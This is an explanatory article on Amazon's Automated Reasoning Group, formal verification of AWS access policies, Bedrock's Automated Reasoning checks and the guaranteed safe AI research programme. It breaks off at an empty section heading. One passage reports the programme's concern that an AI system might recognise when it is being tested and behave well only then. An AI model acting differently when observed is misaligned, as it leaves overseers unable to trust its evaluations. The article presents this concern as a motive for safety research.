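# Amazon's Automated Reasoning Group and Guaranteed Safe AI

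## What automated reasoning is, and what guaranteed safe AI asks for

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, rents computers, storage and software to other organisations. For more than a decade it has also employed specialists in mathematical logic to prove that parts of its systems behave as intended. The computer scientist Byron Cook founded the company's Automated Reasoning Group to do this work. Guaranteed safe AI is a newer research programme that aims to give advanced AI systems mathematical guarantees against causing harm. A group of mostly academic researchers named it in 2024. Both efforts use the same logic and some of the same tools. They moved closer together in December 2024, when AWS previewed Automated Reasoning checks, a product that tests a chatbot's answers against formal rules.

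### Formal verification

Formal verification means using mathematical logic to prove that a system has some property. In an interview for the AWS security blog, Cook illustrates this with Euclid's proof of the Pythagorean theorem, which covers every right-angled triangle. No amount of measuring could establish the theorem for all of them. Similarly, a proof about a program covers every configuration the program might reach.

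Automated reasoning is the attempt to find such proofs by computer. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, defined it in All Things Distributed's *Curious about automated reasoning* as an algorithmic search through the infinite set of theorems in mathematical logic. Cook chose the group's name because he wanted to automate all the reasoning that formal verification requires. Amazon now uses the term more loosely. *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) describes it as a field that uses logic to "prove, disprove, or analyze system behaviors", which includes finding bugs as well as proving.

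A verification starts from a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. In All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (2026), Cook gives the example that calls to two procedures, p() and q(), must strictly alternate. Suppose p() locks a file and q() unlocks it. The engineer or a tool then builds a model of the program, a mathematical description of the steps it can take. If every possible run of the model alternates the two calls, a proof exists. Any run that doesn't is a counterexample. For example, an error might make the program quit early, skip q(), and call p() again while the file is still locked. Engineers often value the counterexample more than the proof because it shows them what to fix.

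Ordinary testing tries only some of a system's possible runs, and a system made of many computers has far too many to try them all. Brooker gives the example of Paxos, a protocol that several machines use to agree on a value. A single round among three machines can happen in more than 90,000 different orders, even if no messages are lost or duplicated.

A proof guarantees its conclusion only if its assumptions are true. In AWS's *An unexpected discovery*, Cook says that automated reasoning does not achieve perfection, because it depends on assumptions about a system's components and environment. A model may assume, for example, that the compiler and the processor have no bugs. It may also assume that numbers in a program behave like mathematical integers. The statement "x + 1 is greater than x" is true of every whole number, but it is false in a 32-bit register when x is the largest value,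 2,147,483,647, because adding one wraps round to a large negative number. A program can therefore fail even though a proof about mathematical integers is valid.

The specification is another kind of premise. A proof that p() and q() alternate does not show that the program wrote the right data to the file while it held the lock. Writing down what one wants can be the harder part of the job. Cook says one of the field's biggest challenges is getting groups of people to agree on rules and on what the rules mean, and that Amazon had this difficulty when it tried to define exactly what its own access policies meant. The "mathematical certainty" that Amazon ascribes to its results, as in the title of the group's ten-year retrospective, therefore applies to the step from premises to conclusion, and engineers must establish the premises by other means.

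An automated reasoning tool is also not guaranteed to reach an answer. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Cook became known for Terminator, a tool that settled the question for many real programs by guessing at a proof and improving the guess each time it failed. An automated reasoning tool can therefore show that a property holds, show that it does not, or stop without an answer.

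### Solvers and proof assistants

The Amazon work covered here relies mainly on two kinds of tool. One is the SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which takes a set of logical formulas about numbers, strings and other data and determines whether they can all be true together. To prove that something cannot happen, engineers describe it in formulas and use the solver to show that they cannot all be true together.

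Suppose a shop's code subtracts 20 from any price above 100, and the owner wants to be sure that no customer ever pays a negative amount. The engineer gives the solver three conditions: the price is zero or more, the payment is what the code computes from the price, and the payment is below zero. The solver finds that no values satisfy all three, which proves the property for every price at once. If a programmer had typed 10 instead of 100, the solver would return a counterexample, such as a price of 11, for which the shop would owe the customer 9. The solver needs no guidance in either case, which makes solvers suitable for services that must answer the same sort of question repeatedly without a logician present. The open-source solver cvc5 handles about a billion checks a day across AWS, according to the University of Washington's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security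 to Amazon customers*.

A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof written by a person or, more recently, a language model. It suits statements that a solver usually cannot settle alone, such as the claim that the first n odd numbers always add up to n² (for example, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9). A solver can confirm this for any particular n, but proving it for every n takes an argument by induction. The claim is true for n = 0, where the sum is zero. If it is true for some n, then adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1, which equals (n + 1)², so it is true for n + 1 as well. The proof assistant checks the starting case, the algebra and the use of induction, and rejects the proof if any step is missing.

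Proof assistants can handle much deeper properties than solvers can, but they require much more skilled labour. The amount required is falling. Cook said in February 2026 that language models were making tools such as Isabelle, HOL Light and Lean "vastly easier to use", partly because the models' training data usually includes output from these tools. Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, now works at Amazon.

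### The Automated Reasoning Group

AWS engineers used formal methods before the company had a group dedicated to them. From about 2011, some engineers described the designs of storage and database services in TLA+, a specification language that the computer scientist Leslie Lamport devised for systems in which many things happen at once. A program called a model checker then searched the reachable states of a simplified version of the design for bad ones. Engineers ran these design checks alongside their ordinary work.

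Cook joined Amazon in December 2014 after a decade at Microsoft Research, according to TWIML AI's *Byron Cook*. He told Pavlus (2025) that he was looking for the place with "the biggest blast radius", and he concluded that it was the cloud (*The Hallucination Slayer*, a Fast Company profile that also appears online as Kognitos' *How Amazon fights AI hallucinations with formal reasoning*). AWS dates the group's founding to 2015, and Amazon Science's *A decade of mathematical certainty* dates its public launch to 2016. Cook first reported to Stephen Schmidt, then chief information security officer, and had to start with cloud security. Some colleagues were doubtful, but they were persuaded as the group found flaws that expert reviewers had missed for years, including one in the service that protects customers' encryption keys.

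By October 2018 the group had more than 20 members and was part of AWS Security, according to AdaCore's *Amazon Relies on Formal Methods for the Security of AWS* (2018). AdaCore sells verification tools and so had reason to welcome the news, but the figures it quotes are Cook's. In 2017 his colleagues applied provers or model checkers to cryptographic protocols, hypervisors (the software that keeps customers' virtual machines separate), start-up code and network designs. In many cases the tools ran again automatically before each new version went live. Calls from AWS services to the group's reasoning tools rose ten-thousandfold that year.

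Cook gave a keynote at a logic conference in Oxford in July 2018. In Amazon Science's *Automated reasoning at Amazon*, he recalls that Marijn Heule, a prominent researcher on solvers, found him at the banquet afterwards and asked for a job.

Cook still led the group in January 2026, when Nihill (2026) interviewed him for *AWS's Automated Reasoning Group has a way to fight AI hallucinations*. He now reports to Swami Sivasubramanian, the AWS vice president for agentic AI (AI systems that take actions as well as produce text). A 2026 AWS job advertisement, *Applied Scientist, Agentic Automated Reasoning*, calls the team the "Agentic Automated Reasoning Group". Other specialists work elsewhere in Amazon, including a hardware verification team at Annapurna, its chip-design unit, and a team in AWS Security that tracks where data flows. Cook told Pavlus that he believed he had assembled the largest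 group of automated reasoning experts in the technology industry, an estimate that comes without a headcount.

### The guaranteed safe AI programme

In May 2024, while the group was turning towards AI, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues published *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper with 17 authors. Dalrymple was at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public research funder, and Skalse was at Oxford. Their co-authors included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, three of the best-known scientists to have warned of catastrophe from AI, and several specialists in formal methods. One of these specialists, Clark Barrett of Stanford, had worked for decades on the family of solvers that includes cvc5.

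Regulators expect the makers of aircraft, nuclear power stations and medical devices to show that their products are safe to a high standard. Proponents of guaranteed safe AI argue that AI systems may soon be at least as dangerous, and note that some experts believe systems more intelligent than people could threaten human survival. They conclude that, above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to prove that their systems are safe, and that tests alone cannot prove this.

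Tests give only limited evidence that a system is safe. Red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a system into bad behaviour, can reveal failures but cannot show that none remain. OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months, but users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. A developer might instead collect statistics, but showing that failures are very rare takes a lot of data. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, the conventional 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate is about three per million miles. Lowering that limit by a factor of a thousand takes a thousand times as many miles without a failure. The result also applies only while conditions stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers might grow more aggressive around autonomous cars once they get used to them.

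For advanced AI, the authors add a worry that doesn't apply to cars. A system might recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then, so its test results would be no guide to its later behaviour. This is the strongest part of the argument, because more testing of the same kind would not solve the problem. The authors still want developers to test, as part of a portfolio that uses inexpensive empirical checks now and adds stronger methods later.

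Their proposal has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world outside it;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

Ordinary formal verification already has a specification and a verifier. Guaranteed safe AI also requires a world model, which is the larger demand. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that without one, we can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, whereas safety usually concerns the effects of those outputs. For example, we can prove that a program never prints a certain string without a world model, but proving that its advice never injures anyone requires a mathematical account of people and what they do with advice.

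The paper's appendix defines these parts formally. An AI system is a policy π, a rule that chooses the next action from the history of observations and actions so far. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next. It returns a set rather than a single distribution to allow for uncertainty that can't be reliably quantified. The specification ψ assigns each pairing of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1. The verifier V computes or bounds ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible range. Nobody needs to understand how π works internally, so long as each of its outputs has to pass the verifier before it reaches the world.

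The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system will always satisfy the specification, for all inputs, relative to the world model. A guarantee may also be a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a limit that converges on the true value with more computation. The specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover all future effects of the system that are relevant to the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible.

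Since no world model will be perfect, the paper gives a simple way to adjust a proof's guarantee for doubt about the model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound falls quickly as n grows. Over a thousand steps, it is about 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand and about 90 per cent if ε is one in ten thousand. A long-running AI agent would therefore need either an extraordinarily good model or short periods of operation between fresh verifications. The paper suggests using short periods as one way to make the task tractable.

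### Grading the components

Dalrymple and colleagues also grade each component by how much safety it would provide if someone built it successfully. The scales have different lengths, so the same grade means different things for different components.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the code | None | No quantitative guarantee |
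| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc testing |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Natural language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Tests from a template with random variation |
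| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws | Logic at the top, with neural networks standing for some human concepts | Automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in all possible worlds | AI-written parts, all audited by people | Automated attacks that also use the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
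| 7 | | Everything that humans might want, in all contexts | The same search, aimed first at likely trouble |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered at any time |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including formal proof |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A formal proof reaches level 9, which *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* treats as sufficient because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check even a proof too long for anyone to read. The methods of Amazon's group start near the top of this scale.

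A high level can be easy to reach, however, if the specification is undemanding. A proof that a sorting program returns its items in order, whatever the input, needs almost no model of the outside world. It comes close to level 5 for its world model and level 9 for its verifier, but it has nothing to do with whether an AI system is dangerous. A single system may also use different levels for different parts. The paper suggests modelling a machine's sensors rigorously and its dealings with people much more loosely.

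The obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. Both replies are fair. Its third reply, that accurate enough models must be possible if AI systems can plan well enough to endanger humanity, is weaker. A dangerous plan needs to be right only about the events it exploits, while a guarantee has to cover every course of action the system might take. The specification raises a similar difficulty, and the paper concedes much of it. Requiring that a chatbot never give harmful advice means defining harm, and people disagree about the edge cases. Any measurable proxy for harm may also stop matching actual harm once a capable system optimises against it.

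Perhaps for that reason, the paper allows for starting small. One of its worked examples is using language models to translate programs from one programming language into another. The specification is that the new program does the same as the old one and lacks certain security flaws, and the world model consists only of constraints on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. Another example is managing a data centre that must keep its tenants apart. The paper also mentions machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Several of these are close to what a cloud company might want for commercial reasons.

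The two communities use the word "safety" differently. In formal methods, a safety property is any requirement that some specified bad event never happens, and the event can be as harmless as two procedure calls in the wrong order. Cook's usage fits this sense when he speaks of proving safety properties of systems of AI agents. His example is a bank whose agents must not pass information between its consumer and investment arms. Dalrymple and colleagues state in a footnote that they mean the most important requirements on an AI system's behaviour, not the strict technical sense. A company can therefore prove many safety properties without addressing the dangers that prompted the 2024 paper.

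To compare each of Amazon's uses of formal methods with the guaranteed safe AI programme, one can ask what served as its world model, who wrote its specification and how much that specification covered, what the verifier established, and what harm the proof was meant to prevent. The same solver might show that a stranger cannot read a hospital's stored files, that a chatbot's answer agrees with an airline's refund policy, or that an AI agent cannot make a payment above its limit. None of these results is yet a guarantee about what a highly capable AI system would do to the world.

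## Proving who can reach data in the cloud

The Automated Reasoning Group's first large success was with access policies, the rules by which AWS customers decide who may use their files, databases and encryption keys. A mistake in these rules can expose data even when every computer works correctly. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2026) cites leaks at Dow Jones and Verizon in which the systems behaved as configured, but the configuration did not match what the administrators believed they had written.

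The group built Zelkova, a tool that translates a policy into logic and uses SMT solvers to answer questions about it. Most customers use Zelkova through other products. Amazon's file storage service, S3, keeps files in containers called "buckets", and S3 Block Public Access stops customers from accidentally opening their files to the public. Customers write their policies in AWS's Identity and Access Management (IAM) system, and IAM Access Analyzer lists the outsiders who can reach their resources.

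### From a policy to a formula

*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova. Every request to AWS has a principal (the person, account or program that makes it), an action (such as reading a file) and a resource (such as the file). It may also include other details, such as the sender's internet address. A policy is a list of statements, each of which allows or denies the requests that match it. AWS grants a request if at least one allow statement matches it and no deny statement does, regardless of the order of the statements.

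These rules translate directly into logic. Let A₁, A₂ and so on be the conditions in the allow statements, and D₁, D₂ and so on those in the deny statements. The policy then allows exactly the requests that satisfy

(A₁ ∨ A₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(D₁ ∨ D₂ ∨ …)

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Each condition is a smaller formula about strings, numbers or addresses. For example, the pattern "cs240/*" becomes the requirement that the file's name begin with "cs240/". The solver treats the parts of the request as unknowns, so a single formula covers every possible request. Nobody could check them one by one, since there are 10¹² possible AWS account numbers and 2¹²⁸ possible addresses in the newer internet format alone.

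An exact translation also catches errors that a search for suspicious patterns would miss. The Zelkova paper compares two nearly identical policies for a message queue, both of which appear to accept messages only from a source called "mytopic". One of them uses a weaker operator, which checks the source only if the request includes one. A request without a source passes the check, so anyone can send messages to the queue. Zelkova correctly marks only this policy as open to the world.

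### Comparing two policies

Zelkova's basic operation is a comparison. Policy X is no more permissive than policy Y exactly when no request r satisfies

X(r) ∧ ¬Y(r)

The solver either proves that X allows nothing that Y refuses or finds a request that X allows and Y refuses. Running the test in both directions shows whether X is less permissive than Y, more permissive, or equivalent, or whether the two are incomparable because each allows something the other refuses.

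Backes and colleagues illustrate this with a university course that keeps its exam files in a bucket. Suppose that policy X is what the staff want and policy Y is what somebody wrote:

- X allows students to read Exam.pdf, and teaching assistants to read both Exam.pdf and Answer.pdf.
- Y allows everyone to read every file in the folder cs240, but denies students Answer.pdf.

An administrator who tried the obvious cases would find nothing wrong with Y. Students can read the exam but not the answers, and assistants can read both. To compare the policies for every case, write p for the principal and f for the file, and leave out the action, which is always reading:

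X: (p = students ∧ f = Exam.pdf) ∨ (p = assistants ∧ (f = Exam.pdf ∨ f = Answer.pdf))

Y: (f is in cs240) ∧ ¬(p = students ∧ f = Answer.pdf)

The formula X ∧ ¬Y has no solution, because Y refuses only requests for files outside the folder and students' requests for the answers, and X allows neither. X is therefore no more permissive than Y. The reverse formula, Y ∧ ¬X, has many solutions. In one, p is a stranger and f is Answer.pdf. Y's only deny statement applies to students, so anyone on the internet who is not taking the course can read the answers. In another, p is a student and f is ClassRoster.pdf, if the folder contains such a file. In 2018 Zelkova reported only the result of the comparison, and its developers left showing users the offending request for future work.

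The same comparison lets administrators state a specification without learning a new language, because they can write it as another policy and check that the real one allows nothing more. The university might write a policy that allows reading only from its own network and allows every other action from anywhere. If the real policy is no more permissive than this one, nobody outside the network can read the files. Administrators can also check that the real policy allows enough access. If it is at least as permissive as a policy that gives a certain user access, that user has not lost access.

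### Asking the question for the customer

Few customers will write such requirements. In the keynote *A billion SMT queries a day*, Rungta (2022), the director of applied science for AWS Identity, says that Zelkova's answer is correct only if the question is the right one. AWS services therefore choose the questions for their customers.

S3 Block Public Access checks whether a bucket's policy allows public access, and AWS rejects any new policy that does. AWS has switched the feature on for all new buckets since April 2023. Bouchet, Cook and colleagues (2020) report in *Block Public Access* that the feature analysed millions of policies a day. It first removes the parts of a policy that give access only to trusted parties. Often nothing remains, which shows that the policy isn't public without the need for a solver.

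This proof needs an exact definition of "public", and AWS had to devise one. *Understanding S3 Block Public Access* explains that the definition depends on whether a stranger could gain access, not on how many people have it. A policy open to one organisation is not public, even if the organisation has hundreds of thousands of users, because somebody controls who belongs to it. Another policy admits only users called Alice who belong to a finance department and an organisation, use two-factor authentication and a secure connection, and come from a particular address on a private network. It is public because a stranger can create an account that meets all of these conditions.

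AWS had to make a more arbitrary choice about how many internet addresses a policy could admit. A company may own millions of addresses, but a policy that lists hundreds of blocks of that size could admit the whole internet. D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues (2024) report in *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies* that AWS set the limit at 2²⁴, or 16,777,216 addresses, after talking to customers. Its tool can prove that a policy stays within this limit, but not that the limit is right. SMT solvers aren't designed to count solutions, so the tool divides the addresses into groups that the policy treats alike. It tests one address from each group and adds up the sizes of the groups that have access. The check took less than three seconds for 99.999 per cent of 700,000 policies.

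IAM Access Analyzer, which AWS launched on 2 December 2019, leaves more of the judgement to the customer. Its developers changed the question from "is this policy correct?" to "who has access?", as Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, put it. Suppose a policy allows requests from network A, network B or organisation 2, but denies requests from network B unless they come from organisation 1. The tool produces three findings. Access is open to

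- anyone on network A;
- anyone in organisation 2;
- members of organisation 1 on network B.

The tool starts from the finding "everyone" and splits a finding into narrower ones only where Zelkova shows that it is too broad. Every request that the policy allows falls under some finding, so a customer who accepts all the findings has accepted everything the policy permits. A finding can also include people whom the policy refuses. For example, "anyone in organisation 2" includes members on network B, who are refused. The developers accept this imprecision to keep the list short.

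The evaluation used 165 policies from real use, chosen because each had at least ten possible findings. For 64 per cent of these policies, the tool reported at most a fifth of the possible findings. Customers archive the findings that show access they intended and edit the policy to remove the others. The analysis runs again whenever a policy changes.

### Why access control suits proof

Access policies are much easier to reason about than ordinary programs. Their language has no loops, so Turing's result about programs that may never stop doesn't apply, and an algorithm can in principle settle every question that Zelkova handles. It might take a very long time, because wildcards such as "*" make the general problem PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Real policies are rarely that hard, and in 2018 Zelkova answered 99 per cent of a million randomly chosen questions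 within 160 milliseconds. It returns "unknown" when the solvers run out of time or a policy contains something it cannot translate.

The policy language also has a defined meaning, although AWS took years to formalise all of it. Zelkova modelled one policy at a time, but several policies often decide a request together. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user role called Ace in account 111 that wants to read a bucket in account 222. The bucket's policy allows account 111 but does not mention Ace. The administrator of account 111 has separately given Ace permission to read the bucket. AWS allows the request because the administrator has passed the account's permission on to Ace. Zelkova, analysing the bucket's policy alone, finds no permission for Ace. Combining its answers for the two policies with "and" would therefore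 wrongly predict a refusal.

Barnett and colleagues built a model that represents such delegation explicitly. They tested it against the software that makes the decisions and the official documentation. The unusual cases they found led AWS to correct the documentation.

They could do this because Amazon runs the software that enforces the policies. The company can compare its model with the real system and change either one when they differ. It has since replaced the system with a new authorization engine. *Formally verified cloud-scale authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, 2025) describes the engine, which took four years to build in Dafny, a programming language with verification built in. Before deploying it in 2024, the team compared its specification with the old engine's behaviour on 10¹⁵ samples from real use. AWS calls the engine a billion times a second. Someone modelling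 traffic, disease or human behaviour can correct the model but cannot rewrite the system being modelled to match it.

### A billion queries a day

In 2018 AWS services called Zelkova between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. By 2022 Rungta was reporting a billion solver queries a day. The two figures measure different things, since Zelkova sends each question to several solvers at once and takes the first answer. Whalen reports in *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale* that solvers are used more than a billion times a day across Amazon, including for checks of networks, code and hardware. A more recent figure of about a billion a day is for the solver cvc5 alone. These figures show that solvers have become routine infrastructure at AWS, but they don't measure how many leaks the checks have prevented.

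"Cvc" stands for "cooperating validity checker". Clark Barrett, a longtime developer of the tool who has since joined Amazon part-time, learned from Cook's 2018 Oxford keynote that the company was using it. Amazon then helped to fund the development of cvc5. In the University of Washington article, Barrett says that a change to the solver's code makes it do better about 80 per cent of the time and worse about 20 per cent.

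When Amazon tried to replace the older solver CVC4 with cvc5, it compared them on about 15,000 test queries. The new solver answered some that the old one could not, but ran out of time on others that the old one could answer. Block Public Access treats a bucket as public when the solver runs out of time. This is the cautious choice, but it means that a solver upgrade could lock customers out of their own data even though they had changed nothing. The cvc5 developers fixed the cause of the timeouts, but CVC4 remained twice as fast on many easy queries, so Amazon kept both.

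A faulty solver could also give a wrong answer. If it finds a request that breaks a rule, engineers can check the result by running that request through the policy, but if it reports that no such request exists, they have to trust it unless it also supplies a proof that another program can check. In October 2019, Cook named proving the soundness of SMT solvers as an open problem for Amazon, according to CPS-VO's notes of a talk, *Formal Methods at Scale*. The more recent *Extending DRAT to SMT* describes a proof format for cvc5 and a checker for it that is partly verified in Lean.

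### Reaching a machine over the network

Who can reach a resource depends on the network as well as on permissions. Customers connect their machines into virtual networks, where firewalls and routing rules determine which traffic can pass. *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks* (Backes, Bayless and colleagues, 2019) describes Tiros, a tool that applies the same approach to these networks. Tiros combines more than 240 general rules about how AWS network components behave with a snapshot of one customer's network. The customer can then check, for example, whether anyone on the internet can log in remotely to any of the machines.

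Tiros sends no traffic, so it can cover paths that nobody has tried. It can also follow chains of machines. A database server with no connection to the internet is still exposed if an intruder can log in to a web server and from there to the database.

On 10,000 customer networks from December 2018, MonoSAT, one of Tiros's solvers, needed between 0.8 and 2.6 seconds. It could handle 100,000 machines in most tests on artificial networks, but one network of 10,000 machines took it almost an hour because the network had so many separate paths. Another solver, Soufflé, finished the same network in 81 seconds. Amazon built Tiros into its security product Amazon Inspector. All Things Distributed also lists VPC Reachability Analyzer, which checks whether one point in a customer's virtual network can reach another, among the AWS tools that use automated reasoning.

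### What the administrator wanted

A proof about a policy does not show that the administrator wanted what the policy allows. If the exam policy's author had meant to publish the answers, the solver would find the same solutions, but nothing would need fixing. People have to compare the policy with their intentions, which they can do only if they understand what it permits.

Vatsa and colleagues, who work at the Stevens Institute of Technology rather than Amazon, tested how well people understand policies. They recruited 41 graduate students and current or former software engineers, who rated their experience with AWS policies at about 3 out of 5 on average. Each participant did two tasks using the policy's raw text and then repeated them with PolicySummarizer, the researchers' tool. In one task, they had to say which files a policy exposed when one very broad statement was hidden among several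 restrictive ones. In the other, they had to list the access that a rewritten policy added or removed. The two versions looked different but allowed the same requests, so the right answer was that the rewrite added and removed nothing.

| What participants had to identify | Correct with raw text | Correct with PolicySummarizer |
|---|---|---|
| All the files that the policy exposed | 25 of 41 | 41 of 41 |
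| One exposed file outside the intended bucket | 29 of 41 | 35 of 41 |
| Access that the rewrite added | 18 of 41 | 39 of 41 |
| Access that the rewrite removed | 16 of 41 | 38 of 41 |

Accuracy on the last and hardest question rose from 39 to 93 per cent. Most people working from the raw text wrongly reported a loss of access.

PolicySummarizer first derives an exact pattern for the names of all the files a policy lets people reach. This pattern can be thousands of characters long, so a language model proposes a shorter version. The tool then measures how far the two patterns overlap, for names up to a set length, and shows the exact one if the overlap is too small. The researchers had reason not to rely on a language model alone. On a test where half the requests should succeed, the reasoning models they tried, including the now outdated Grok 3, correctly predicted whether a policy would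 allow a request only 59 to 68 per cent of the time.

Everyone used the raw text first, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the same policies twice. Vatsa and colleagues estimated this effect by assuming that practice explained the whole gain on the question about one exposed file, in which case it would have raised the hardest score to about 28 or 29 out of 41, well short of 38. The study covered only two scenarios and compared the tool with raw text rather than with Amazon's products. Zelkova could have proved at once that the two versions in the second task were equivalent. The result is good evidence that people misread policies and that an exact summary helps, but it doesn't show that Amazon's tools are worse than PolicySummarizer.

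### The three components

In guaranteed safe AI terms, the world model here is the formal description of the policy language and the engine that applies it. It covers every possible request, so the proof needs no assumptions about who will send requests or why. In that respect it comes close to level 5 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, where a specification must hold in all possible worlds. However, the model covers only the decision to allow or deny a request. It assumes that AWS has identified the sender correctly, so a thief with an employee's password counts as the employee. It also doesn't cover what authorised readers do with a file after they download it.

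The specification is a set of hand-written formal rules for limited properties, which is level 3. Either the customer writes it as a second policy, or AWS writes it as its definition of "public". Access Analyzer has no written specification, and the customer judges each finding instead. AWS's conversations with customers about the address limit are a modest commercial version of the collective deliberation that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend.

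The verifier is a set of solvers whose answers, if the solvers are sound, amount to formal proofs at level 9. They prevent outsiders from reading or changing data. No AI system is involved, because a policy is a fixed text that the engine applies mechanically, but the principal making a request could be an AI agent. A proof that a policy denies the agent access to a bucket would hold however capable the agent was, as long as it could not change the policy, obtain someone else's credentials or break the software that enforces the policy.

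## How Automated Reasoning checks test a chatbot's answer

Administrators write access policies in a formal language, but organisations write most of their other rules, such as those on refunds or parental leave, in ordinary English. Chatbots built on language models now answer questions about these rules, and they sometimes give false answers in a confident tone, an error known as hallucination. Cook recalls in *The Great Security Update*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that AWS customers began asking in early 2023 whether chatbots were correct. He considers a policy based on the Family and Medical Leave Act, a US law on unpaid leave, very similar to an access policy for an S3 bucket.

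Automated Reasoning checks apply the group's methods to rules of this kind. First, language models turn a document into logical rules, which someone who knows the subject can correct. Then, whenever a chatbot answers a question about the document, language models translate the question and answer into logic, and an SMT solver determines whether the answer follows from the rules.

### From preview to general release

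AWS previewed Automated Reasoning checks on 3 December 2024 as part of Guardrails, a set of safeguards in Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for using AI models. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), customers had to request access, and only the company's Oregon region offered the preview. AWS's *Prevent factual errors from LLM hallucinations with mathematically sound Automated Reasoning checks* demonstrates it on an invented airline. A passenger at the airport has a ticket with a misspelled surname, and the chatbot says she can correct it there at any time. The airline accepts corrections only by email, so the check marks the answer invalid and displays the rule the answer broke.

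The preview accepted documents of up to 6,000 characters and returned a verdict of valid, invalid or no data (AWS, *Minimize generative AI hallucinations with Amazon Bedrock Automated Reasoning checks*). AWS released the product generally on 6 August 2025 in six American and European regions (AWS, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, 2025). AWS advertised "up to 99%" accuracy, a figure that depends heavily on how one counts errors. The released version could process about 100 pages at once and let customers save and rerun their tests (AWS, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy*, 2025). Customers could also use it to check answers from models that AWS does not host, including those of OpenAI and Google.

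AWS extended the product to Australia in June 2026 (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney*, 2026). Its other changes since the general release have mostly made it easier for customers to correct their rules.

### Turning a document into rules

Suppose a company's handbook contains the rule that full-time employees with at least 12 months' service are eligible for leave. A language model reads this sentence and creates three variables. `isFullTime` and `eligibleForLeave` are each either true or false, and `tenureMonths` is a whole number. The model then writes a rule that connects them:

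`(=> (and isFullTime (>= tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForLeave)`

This is SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers, which puts each operator before the things it applies to. The symbol `=>` means "implies", so the rule means that if an employee is full-time and has at least 12 months' service, they are eligible. A variable can also be a decimal number or one value from a fixed list, such as the types of leave.

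Each variable has an English description, which language models later use to match people's words to the variables. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, these descriptions matter more than anything else for accurate translation. If the description of `tenureMonths` is just "How long the employee has worked", a model may fail to convert "two years" to 24.

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, explains how the product handles a whole document. The product splits the text into passages, and a language model picks out the statements it can express in logic and writes variables and rules for them. If the result contains a syntax error, the product gives the error to the model, which tries again. The product then combines the rules from all the passages. Two passages may use different variables for the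 same thing, such as `tenureMonths` and `monthsOfService`, so the product looks for variables with similar meanings and merges them.

Researchers call this kind of translation autoformalization. In mathematics, they usually start from a theory that people have already formalized, so a language model only has to translate the problem. Automated Reasoning checks use language models to translate both the background rules and the statement to test, so either translation can introduce errors.

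The product uses only part of SMT-LIB. Its rules can do arithmetic, compare values and combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not", but they cannot express that something holds for every employee or for at least one. An and colleagues chose this restriction because documents written for human readers rarely need complex statements of that sort. However, the rules may multiply variables, and no algorithm can settle every question about products of unknown whole numbers. A solver may therefore be unable to answer some questions here even with unlimited time, which is not the case for Zelkova's questions about access policies.

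Some English sentences are hard to turn into rules. AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* contrasts the leave rule above with one that lets "eligible employees" apply for leave "subject to manager approval". The second rule does not define eligibility, and it depends on a manager's decision that cannot be predicted from the document. AWS suggests that customers with complicated documents first ask a language model to rewrite them as "if … then" statements and compare the result with the original.

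### Correcting the rules

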